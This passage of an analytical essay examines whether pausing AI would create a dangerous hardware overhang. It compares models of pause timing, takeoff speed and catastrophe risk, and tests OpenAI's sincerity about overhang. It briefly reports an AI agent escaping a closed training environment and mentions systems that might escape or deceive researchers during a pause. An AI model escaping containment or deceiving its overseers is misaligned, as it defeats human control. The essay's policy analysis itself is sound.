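Without any policy response, going faster lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The newer text, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, gives a more general version of this condition, in which faster growth makes the transition riskier if the hazard is a strictly convex function of the rate of experimentation, rising ever more steeply as that rate increases.

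Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stretch of AI progress would take ten months and that state and step hazard are each 0.01 a month, for a total of 0.20. A pause beforehand adds 0.01 and lets the developer cover the stretch in five months, which cuts state hazard over the stretch from 0.10 to 0.05. If step hazard is proportional to speed, it doubles to 0.02 a month but still adds up to 0.10 over five months, so the total falls to 0.16. If step hazard rises with the square of speed, it is 0.04 a month, or 0.20 over five months, and the total rises to 0.26 even though the developer spends half as long with dangerous models.

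The table applies the same change to Gan's scenario, keeping the risk without a pause at 75% and varying ζ for the 12-month pause at the start.

| ζ | Step hazard when speed doubles | Change in cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | −0.17 | 70.3% |
| 1.5 | 2.8× | −0.04 | 73.9% |
| 2 | 4× | +0.11 | 77.7% |

The break-even value is about 1.6. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and there are plausible reasons for it to be on either side of 1. Hurried developers may build the next model before they finish testing the last one, so that one undetected fault affects several generations, and regulators and security teams can respond to only so many new problems a month. Both effects would raise ζ. But some precautions cover many risks at once, which would lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is testing wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which helps no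 matter how many risky biological experiments are under way. A monitoring system that covered all of a company's models might do the same for AI.

A high ζ matters more when the speed-up is large. Gan's developer moves at most twice as fast after the pause. If a backlog shortened a one-year intelligence explosion to seven weeks, progress would be about seven times as fast. Total step hazard would then be about 2.7 times as large with ζ at 1.5, and more than seven times as large with ζ at 2. State hazard can fall at most to zero, so even a moderately high ζ would make such a speed-up dangerous.

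In their revised abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a broader argument for speed. They argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation isn't safe, and the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Faster growth brings protective technologies sooner and makes societies rich enough to pay for more safety. But this argument concerns technology as a whole over a very long period, and most other technologies could still advance during a one- or two-year pause in frontier AI. In the 2024 version, they also warn that their results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

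### How the starting risk changes the answer

How much a jump adds to the danger depends on how dangerous AI would have been without it. In his criticism of Plan A, written for Forethought, Davidson compares two cases. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can hardly increase the risk. But if the risk is 10% and only a shortage of compute prevents an explosion, a backlog that ends the shortage could increase the risk greatly.

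If the risk without a delay is 99%, a delay can add at most one percentage point and could remove up to 99. Pessimists therefore have little to lose from an overhang, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares give it so little weight. People who think AI will probably go well without a pause have much more reason to worry about an overhang, because at a starting risk of 10%, a delay could add up to 90 points and can remove at most ten.

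These limits don't show how large the effects would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 10% without an explosion and 40% with one. If a backlog raises the chance of an explosion from zero to 50%, the total risk rises to 25%. Preparation during the delay would have to cut the risk in both cases by 60% to bring the total back to 10%, which would be hard to achieve in a short pause. If the backlog made an explosion only 10% likely, the total risk would be 13%, and a cut of less than a quarter would be enough.

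In Gan's equation, by contrast, a lower starting risk scales down every hazard together. If the probability without a pause were 25% instead of 75%, the 12-month pause at the start would lower it by about 2.7 points. At 10%, the reduction would be 1.2 points. Both starting probabilities are realistic, since Gan cites a 25% forecast of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from the group Samotsvety Forecasting, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. The pause still lowers the risk in these cases because Gan assumes that it only changes the pace of a takeoff that was coming anyway, whereas in Davidson's 10% case it creates a new danger.

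A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* averaged the chance of survival over two possible worlds. In the pessimistic one, takeoff is fast and safety is hard, and the chance of survival is zero if companies hurry and 1% if they don't. In the moderate one, overhangs matter a great deal, and hurrying raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives an average of 25% and holding back gives 3%. The reasoning is sound, because a policy should be judged mainly by the worlds where it makes a difference. But nearly all of the gain comes from the assumed jump to 50%. If hurrying raised survival in the moderate world only from 5% to 6%, both policies would average 3%.

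### Moving fast and then pausing near the end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, which means moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Much of his case for speed is about saving lives rather than about overhang. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive now. If they can expect another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

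Waiting may still be better than launching immediately, because safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the value inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

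With an initial risk of 20%, and safety work that removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 3.2 years. If the work removes 90% a year, 15 months is enough. If it removes only 1%, waiting isn't worthwhile, because more people would die in the meantime than the extra safety would save. An initial risk of 50%, with safety work again removing a fifth a year, would justify a wait of about seven years.

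Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to become AGI, because researchers can study the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. In his model, progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, stays fast for about another year, and then slows. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

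This argument takes the same view of late months as the case for short timelines, but adds a pause when those months are worth most. A short pause also leaves little unused hardware. At a growth rate of 2.6× a year, the world's AI compute would grow about 1.6-fold in six months, compared with 18-fold in three years. With the exponent Davidson used, six months' growth would shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to a little under nine months. Bostrom lists a compute or algorithmic overhang among the ways a badly run pause could backfire. In his extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern it any more.

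His timetable depends heavily on whose lives count. Someone who also cares about all future generations has much more to lose from extinction and could accept a far longer delay to make it less likely. He also assumes the windfall. It is reasonable to expect researchers to learn a lot from the finished system, but nobody knows whether they would learn enough within a year.

Gan tests the value of late months in a version of the model where safety research does work. There, the value of a short pause, per month, is

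*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the protection gained from a month of research, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard of waiting. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains to prevent, and it turns negative in month 15.9. Waiting until the end therefore wastes most of the benefit, unless late research is much better.

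Gan then compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which researchers use the freed compute for safety work. Even if their productivity triples as AI improves, starting at the beginning is still best. Starting later helps noticeably only if their productivity triples and half of what they learn early on no longer applies to the final models. In that case, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the beginning. The fitted numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the sizes are rough, but they suggest that late research must be far more useful than early research to make up for the added exposure.

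The two models differ partly because they make different assumptions about how the AI is used during the pause. In Gan's, the current AI stays in use, which is why a late pause is so dangerous. In Bostrom's, researchers study a system that its developer has not yet fully deployed. If they can contain it, a late pause adds little danger and the safety windfall is worth waiting for. But Gan's warning applies if the system might escape, deceive the researchers or be stolen.

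A late pause also requires developers to stop just when continuing looks most profitable. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use its lead to pause without new regulation, and that the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he puts the present lead at a few months. For a longer pause, the leader would have to persuade its rivals to stop too, or governments would have to make them.

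## Using the result when comparing short and long timelines

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe often break it into parts, such as the chance that powerful AI turns out to be unsafe and the chance that nobody can correct the mistake in time. Many expect short timelines to make several of these parts worse at once. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, the US government has made no major investment in safety research, there are no binding international agreements on such AI, and people have little time to use human-level AI for safety work before something much stronger replaces it. Whoever is in charge may also act in haste and lock in values that nobody has thought through.

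If advanced AI arrived in 2035 or 2045, there would be eight to 18 more years of progress in science and philosophy, and more people would work on safety. Forethought says the effective altruism movement, to which many AI safety researchers belong, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large.

The timeline is therefore a common cause of several dangers, much as a hard winter causes both late trains and burst pipes.

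### Two dangers with a common cause

Suppose a catastrophe requires both that alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, is still unsolved when powerful AI arrives, and that takeoff is too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. Assume that short and long timelines are equally likely. Using invented numbers, each condition has a probability of 0.8 under short timelines and 0.4 under long ones, and the two conditions are independent given the timeline.

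| | Alignment unsolved | Takeoff too fast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Long timeline | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The probability that alignment is unsolved and takeoff is overly fast is 0.40. A forecaster who averaged each condition's probability across short and long timelines and multiplied the averages would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is too low because the two conditions tend to occur in the same futures. Learning that alignment is unsolved raises the probability of a short timeline from a half to two-thirds, which raises that of an overly fast takeoff from 0.6 to 0.67. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.67 gives the correct 0.40.

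The error grows with the number of conditions. If a catastrophe required five conditions, all with the same numbers, the true probability would be 0.17, but multiplying the averages would give 0.08.

### Why long timelines don't mirror short ones

It is tempting to conclude that if short timelines raise every part of the risk, long timelines must lower every part. The second row of the table assumes exactly this. But if the overhang argument is right, spare chips make a fast takeoff more likely when AI comes late, and the takeoff column has to change. Suppose the two probabilities swap places:

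| | Alignment unsolved | Takeoff too fast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Long timeline | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

Multiplying the averages still gives 0.36, which is now too high. Under either timeline, one condition is likely and the other unlikely, so they coincide less often than the averages suggest. For two equally likely timelines, the general rule is

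true probability − product of averages = (*a*ₛ − *a*ₗ) × (*b*ₛ − *b*ₗ) ÷ 4,

where *a* and *b* are the probabilities of the two conditions and the subscripts stand for short and long. The difference is +0.04 in the first table and −0.04 in the second. If one of the conditions doesn't depend on the timeline at all, multiplying the averages gives the right answer.

A forecaster needs the average risk over both timelines, but somebody deciding whether to delay AI needs to compare the rows for short and long timelines. In the first table, moving from a short to a long timeline cuts the risk from 0.64 to 0.16. In the second, it makes no difference, but only because the invented numbers balance. If overhang raised the probability of an overly fast takeoff under long timelines to 0.6 instead of 0.8, the risk would be 0.24, and waiting would still reduce it. If preparation lowered the probability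 of unsolved alignment only to 0.6, the risk would be 0.48, and waiting would increase it. Delay can have opposing effects and still greatly reduce the risk overall, as in Gan's model, where an early pause lowered the risk although development went faster afterwards.

Proliferation could also raise the first column. Even if researchers solve alignment, every developer has to apply the solution. If each independently has a 10% chance of failing to do so, the chance that at least one fails rises from 10% with one developer to 47% with six. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that cheap hardware could let in low-budget developers that can't afford safety teams.

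*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that newcomers may also be less cautious than today's leading developers, most of which at least acknowledge the danger. It predicted that coordination would be easier early on, partly because all the frontier developers were Western at the time. That advantage has shrunk, since Chinese developers are now close behind.

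### Late because of difficulty or because of policy

A forecast that risk is lower if AI arrives late doesn't imply that delaying AI would lower the risk. In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (2022) estimated a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 50% if it arrived between 2040 and 2060, and 45% if it arrived after 2060. He gave lower estimates for later arrival mainly because safety researchers would have more time. He wasn't sure that late arrival would help coordination, because the leading developers might by then care less about alignment.

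Forecasts like these can also reflect what a late arrival would reveal about the technology. If AI takes until 2045 despite everyone's efforts, it was probably hard to build. A government that postponed AI from 2028 to 2045 wouldn't learn that AI was hard to build, so it couldn't count on the same reduction in risk.

If human-level AI arrives late because it is hard to build, Forethought expects a slower takeoff. Obstacles that make each improvement take more time and money would slow progress both before and after human-level AI. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these routes and probably the first that AI will automate, so a late intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on factories.

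Sandberg reached the opposite conclusion because he was thinking of a case where a missing idea holds AI back, whereas Forethought expects the difficulty to persist after AI reaches human level. Forethought's view fits the present better, because chips are scarce and developers are spending heavily to scale up methods that already work. Sandberg's view would fit better if a long stagnation ended with one new method.

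If powerful AI is hard to build, it may also be less safe. Today's language models learn from human writing before any other training, which gives them a good understanding of what people value. If this approach stalls, powerful AI might come from systems that learn from scratch by winning games, and these could be much harder to align. Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to doubt that long timelines make an AI takeover less likely, though it still expects the overall risk to be lower when timelines are long.

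A delay caused by policy is not evidence of a slow takeoff. If AI would have taken off quickly in 2028, a ban until 2033 would leave developers with much the same technology and more chips to run it on. But safety researchers could spend those years studying the kind of model that is likely to matter when the ban ends, whereas a change in AI methods could make much of their work obsolete.

A delay that governments enforced would also be good evidence that they can coordinate. They would have reached an agreement, learned to monitor data centres and shown that they could stop a company from training a model, all of which would help them slow a takeoff later. If AI is late because it is hard to build, there is no such evidence, and companies might race just as recklessly in 2045 as in 2027. Bostrom expects leaders to have more choice over his late pause than over when AGI becomes possible,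 which depends mainly on difficulty and investment.

Governments might not keep that control for long. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that any compute that escapes the restrictions becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress and so lengthen both periods. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

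### How risk could change with the arrival date

The risk from AI could fall the later it arrives, rise, or fall at first and then rise. A simple formula can produce all three shapes. Suppose the risk would be 50% if powerful AI arrived today, and preparation removes about a tenth of what remains each year. Overhang and proliferation add *c* percentage points a year. After *t* years, the risk in percent is

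50 × e^(−0.1*t*) + *c* × *t*.

| Added each year (*c*) | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 30% | 18% | 11% |
| 2 points | 50% | 40% | 38% | 41% |
| 5 points | 50% | 55% | 68% | 86% |

If *c* is 2, the risk is lowest after about nine years. Preparation initially removes about five points of risk a year, so the risk rises from the start only if *c* is at least 5. These numbers are again invented, and nobody has worked out how many points of risk an 18-fold hardware backlog would add.

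Delay reduces AI risk only as long as preparation lowers it faster than overhang and proliferation raise it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a guess that the risk from AI was about 50% in 2022 and would fall by one percentage point a year. Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. The paper puts the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 points a year. It puts the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8% over the century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. On these figures, delay would reduce total risk for decades. But the main comparison leaves out hardware overhang, the effect most likely to reverse this result, which the paper discusses separately without giving a number.

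Carlsmith calculates how fast safety has to improve for a delay to be worthwhile. If the only downside of waiting is a background risk of existential catastrophe of 0.1% a year, an improvement of 0.1 percentage points a year is enough. If the downside is instead that about 0.75% of people die each year who might have lived much longer with superintelligence, the improvement has to be closer to one point a year. Lifland's forecasts fall by 15–20 points over several decades, or roughly half a point a year, which is enough in the first case but probably not in the second. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and thinks several years of delay would easily be worth it in a well-coordinated world. He warns, though, that the background risk could rise as AI makes biological weapons easier to develop.

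Delay would raise risk from the start if the world steadily lost its ability to control very powerful systems and preparation achieved little before the first ones existed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how that ability could disappear. Better algorithms are almost impossible to take back, and chips are hard to track once they have spread. Running a model takes few chips, so a government that failed to prevent the training would have far more hardware to watch.

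Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't conclude that AI should come sooner. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and he wants governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI while this is true. His argument suggests that later AI would be more dangerous only if governments fail to do this. AI that arrived early would also end the period of easy control, since governments would then have to watch everyone who could run it.

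Risk is lowest in the middle if preparation has diminishing returns while other dangers keep growing. It can have this shape without any overhang. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the chance of a good outcome is the chance that humanity survives until it launches superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. The best moment comes when the proportional yearly gain in the second chance equals the yearly background risk of extinction. If launch risk falls at a rate *k* and the background risk is λ, the launch risk at that moment is

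λ ÷ (*k* + λ).

With *k* at 10% a year and λ at 0.1%, people should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1%, which would take 39 years starting from 50%. Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival would accept more risk. If it thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it would launch when the risk fell to 9%, after 17 years.

Forethought also found the middle best, for different reasons. Two of its researchers estimated the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, such as wars and engineered pandemics, assuming no AI takeover. Multiplying their figures gives the chance that at least one of these disasters happens over roughly the next century:

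| AI research fully automated by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26% | 21% |
| 2035 | 23% | 16% |
| 2045 | 29% | 24% |

Early arrival makes it easier for a small group to seize power in the United States. Late arrival makes it more likely that China leads, which both researchers consider worse for concentration of power. It also leaves more years in which a war or pandemic could happen first. The differences are small, and the researchers admit that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have changed their overall ranking of the three dates.

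Evidence that risk will eventually rise is not enough to justify OpenAI's preference for short timelines. If risk is lowest nine years from now and AI would otherwise arrive in two, a delay of several years lowers the risk, even though a delay of several decades might raise it.

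## Testing whether the argument is an excuse for speed

OpenAI's preference for short timelines suited a company that was already trying to build AGI. Its critics suspect that the worry about overhang was an excuse, because OpenAI has spent much of the time since 2023 trying to increase the world's supply of chips. Anyone who feared a growing stock of unused chips would presumably not try to make it grow faster.

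### OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2026

In February 2024, a year after OpenAI's statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about increasing the world's capacity to make chips. One of the newspaper's sources said the project might need $5–7 trillion. Worldwide chip sales the year before were about $527 billion. Under the plan, existing chip makers would run the new factories, and OpenAI would be a major customer. Altman disputed the figure, but in March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the world should invest heavily in making a lot more compute.

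In January 2025, OpenAI announced the Stargate Project with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment fund MGX. The partners intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately.

OpenAI talked more about slowing down in 2026. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed" (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). The first of the company's three goals in the same plan was to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. By mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

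In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must "pace the frontier". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the reply from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who agreed and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment.

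On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

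### The charge

In their If Anyone Builds It essay on hardware overhang, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Altman used overhang in 2023 as an excuse to rush ahead as fast as possible, and that his own rush to build more hardware then showed the excuse to be hollow. They think AI executives typically pick up any argument that might justify racing.

The first part of the charge is overstated. OpenAI preferred AGI to come soon, but it didn't say it would go as fast as possible, and it suggested that developers might one day limit the growth of compute for new models. The second part is harder to answer.

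The blogger Scott Alexander examined OpenAI's reasoning in 2023, before any of the chip plans became public. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he asks readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The promise might be sincere, but the company would keep selling oil in the meantime and would have a strong incentive to believe the threat had not yet arrived.

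Alexander also points out that OpenAI's stated wish for gradual change doesn't justify moving quickly. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

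He therefore guesses at a longer argument behind the statement. If researchers work hard on AI now, they will find most of the easy improvements to algorithms, and compute will become the main constraint. He says compute grows "slowly and conspicuously". A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to find $1 billion for bigger ones. If a criminal group, or an AI acting on its own, placed such an order, other people would probably notice. If researchers do little now, a moderately superhuman AI might later find the easy improvements by itself and become far more capable before anyone noticed.

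This version is mostly about algorithmic overhang, and it explains why a company would hurry its research. But it works only if compute stays scarce, and Stargate, a conspicuous project, is meant to make compute grow quickly.

Alexander doubted that the plan would work even if OpenAI meant it. Companies would have to hurry now, turn cautious at the right moment, and then use whatever lead they had to work on safety rather than profitable products. Governments would have to respond sensibly to the first serious accident. If any of them failed, the world would have given up years of preparation for nothing. He also noted that OpenAI's rivals had matched its recent advances within months, so hurrying had not given it a lasting lead.

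Racing to use up spare hardware may also attract investment in more of it. In the 2023 argument, hardware accumulates while developers wait, but AI progress itself drives much of the investment. Technology companies have paid to restart nuclear power stations for their data centres.

### The defence

OpenAI's best reply is that a chip in use isn't part of an overhang. If the largest AI systems always use a large share of the world's compute, no one can suddenly apply a new method to a large stock of idle chips. OpenAI wanted the new factories so it could buy their chips, and its computing power has grown faster than the world total. On this view, OpenAI has reduced the overhang by taking a larger share of the supply, and Stargate doesn't build a reserve.

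This is a good answer for as long as development continues, but it is weaker if much of the new hardware serves customers. Suppose a company uses 20% of its chips for training and 80% to run its products, and the same chips can do both jobs. It could triple its training compute by moving half of the product chips to training, without buying anything, even though all the chips were already in use.

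The reply also fails if development stops or slows down, and OpenAI planned to slow down at critical junctures. The faster the chip industry is growing when that happens, the larger the backlog will be. If the stock of AI compute were growing 1.5-fold a year, a three-year halt to training would leave 3.4 times as much hardware as before, compared with 18 times at the latest measured rate. According to OpenAI's own theory, then, helping to speed up chip production has made its later slowdown more dangerous.

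OpenAI's views may also have changed. In 2023 it attributed its preference to "many of us" and warned in the same statement that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. Its leaders might have since decided that overhang mattered less than they had thought, or that the benefits of cheap AI for everyone were worth the risk. Either would be a respectable reason to build more chips. But OpenAI could explain such a change, and Altman and Pachocki's plan of June 2026 never mentions overhang.

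A more generous interpretation is that OpenAI has followed the 2023 plan all along. It hurried while AI was relatively weak, and now that AI is speeding up research, it wants to slow down. The September pause and the November proposal both fit this account. The chip building still doesn't fit well, because it increases the backlog just before the period when OpenAI hoped to be careful.

### What the motive can and cannot show

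Altman's reasons for mentioning overhang don't determine whether it is dangerous, because chips would accumulate during a badly designed pause either way. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly separate his motives from the merits of the argument. They reject the argument for other reasons too, including that alignment needs a long series of steps that building stronger AIs sooner won't shorten. Their only advice about motives is that nobody should give an argument extra weight because an AI executive made it.

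People can learn little from a claim that the speaker would have made whether or not it was true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company would warn about overhang 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought the danger had a 50% chance of being serious should move only to 53% after hearing the warning. Suppose also that someone who wants AI to slow down would give the same warning 50% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% if it weren't. Hearing it from that person instead should move the listener from 50% to 83%.

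Davidson is this second kind of speaker. He supports slowing AI, but his criticism of Plan A depends on the danger OpenAI described. His position shows that someone can believe in overhang without wanting to hurry. His calculation deserves attention mainly because readers can check it.

### Four tests of sincerity

Someone who sincerely worries about overhang, and isn't just looking for a reason to continue, should favour limits on chips, or at least explain why they won't work. They should also be able to say when slowing down would be right, estimate how large the overhang would be, and apply the worry to their own plans.

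| | OpenAI | Nora Belrose (2023) | Davidson (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favours limits on chips** | No, it has worked to expand supply | No, she expected a realistic pause to leave hardware alone | Yes |
| **Says when to slow down** | Vaguely in 2023, more clearly in late 2026 | Only if the benefits clearly and greatly outweigh the costs | Yes, though he rejects Plan A's method |
| **Estimates the overhang** | No | No | Yes |
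| **Applies the worry to own plans** | Its proposed limit could let chips and methods pile up | She had no plans to build chips or data centres | Yes, he admits that his alternative has a similar weakness |

OpenAI has improved most on the second test. In 2023, Alexander wanted it to say in advance what would trigger its promises to cooperate on safety, and he set a reminder to check a year later. Pachocki came closer to doing that on 22 November 2026, when he proposed common limits on development. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage, in which developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

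The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own scores, even though they show competitors how far the company has got. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thanked OpenAI for doing this despite the real disadvantage to itself. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage, like this one and the September pause, are better evidence of sincerity than statements are. But the published scores measure progress and don't show how large an overhang would be.

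The measure might also favour OpenAI. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens. If two models predict a word equally well but one splits it into twice as many tokens, that model's difficulty per token is half as great. A simple limit on perplexity per token would therefore stop Anthropic before OpenAI. It would be unfair to read much into this, since Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare across companies and wanted to use other measurements too.

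OpenAI does worst on the fourth test. Unlike a cap on training compute, a limit on perplexity stops developers from using any improvement that would push a model past the limit, so unused methods accumulate along with chips. On the earlier estimates, the backlog after three years would be about 420-fold, compared with 26-fold under a compute cap. The real figure would probably be smaller, because a perplexity limit doesn't stop gains from reinforcement learning and OpenAI wants to raise the limit in steps. But a company worried about overhang would have to address this problem before recommending such a limit.

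There is a good reason to accept some of that backlog, because a compute cap would let acceleration from more efficient use of compute continue. Mowshowitz quotes an observer from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration comes from such efficiency. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that a simple perplexity limit would be good but not as good as other ways to slow AI, partly because developers could game it.

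Nora Belrose, by contrast, worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, when she wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* in September 2023. She argued that a pause would confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, make a fast takeoff more likely, and drive development underground or to countries with weaker rules. Her claim about fast takeoff relied on overhang. She thought any realistic pause would leave out hardware, so chips would keep improving and developers would leap ahead once the pause ended.

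Belrose does poorly on the first three tests, but this is weak evidence against her sincerity. She didn't control any large supply of chips, and someone who thinks governments will never limit hardware has no reason to campaign for such limits. But her conclusion depends on that assumption. If governments could limit chips too, her overhang argument would be a reason to include hardware in a pause rather than reject the pause.

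One critic also objected to her assumption that a pause must end. If governments stopped larger training runs when AI was just below human level, better methods and more compute for running models might still bring it to human level while the limit was in force. Developers would then reach that point without using the backlog for a sudden, much larger training run. That might avoid the jump, but the pause would have to achieve its purpose before AI reached human level.

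Davidson does best on the tests. He would limit hardware rather than software, admits the main weakness of that approach, and says in which circumstances the worry matters most. His estimate for 2033 assumes very fast growth in compute, but he states the assumption, so readers can easily substitute a lower rate.

People on both sides of an online debate about pausing AI ended up with a similar rule, that anyone who raises overhang as an objection should say which pause would cause the problem and how. One participant complained that opponents of a pause treat overhang as decisive when it is a reason to check the numbers and design the pause carefully. Another tried to specify a pause that would cause the problem, in which governments act only after AI has caused mass unemployment. By then AI would be close to automating its own development, and a small improvement in algorithms might be enough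 to defeat limits on compute. The first participant replied that this needs several things to go wrong together, including a pause long enough for algorithms to advance greatly but too short for much progress in safety.

### The suspicion that pacing serves the leaders

By September 2026, people were also asking whether the case for slowing down was an excuse. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that real concern for safety motivates the calls to slow frontier AI development, but argues that slower progress would also help the leading AI companies with several business problems. He calls these problems overhangs too, because they built up as models improved faster than was good for the companies. Slower progress would shrink his overhangs, whereas a compute overhang grows when chips accumulate that developers can't use to build better models.

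Part of his case concerns the software that lets a model work as an agent. Thompson had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to make large profits by designing this software and their models together. He is now less sure, since he has built some himself, and Microsoft uses its own version with models from several companies, including open-weight ones. If customers can easily switch models, a company has more trouble earning back what it spends on its next model. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) similarly suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

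Thompson rejects the doomsday predictions behind much of the safety debate, so he gives commercial explanations more weight. He may still be right about the incentives. But as with OpenAI in 2023, a policy can suit a company and still be good.

Slowing down is also a risky way to protect a lead, because followers catch up if only the leading companies slow down. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would combine pacing with restrictions on its rivals' chips, and Amodei supports both. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has endorsed three bills that would tighten American controls on chips and the machines that make them. Somebody who sincerely feared proliferation would support the same combination, so we can infer little about his motives from it.

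Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true in some cases but not others. On the first test, Amodei does better than OpenAI because he supports some limits on chips, but those limits fall mainly on Chinese competitors. Accepting a limit on Anthropic's own supply would be much stronger evidence.

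## Designing a slowdown that leaves less unused capacity

How much capacity an AI slowdown leaves unused depends largely on what the government chooses to hold back. On the earlier estimates, stopping software but not chips for three years would leave 5–18 times as much hardware as before, while stopping both would leave about 1.25 times as much. Most proposals let something grow, either because people want the benefits or because it is hard to stop. They also differ in what would happen if the restrictions ended overnight.

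### Plan A and its safeguards

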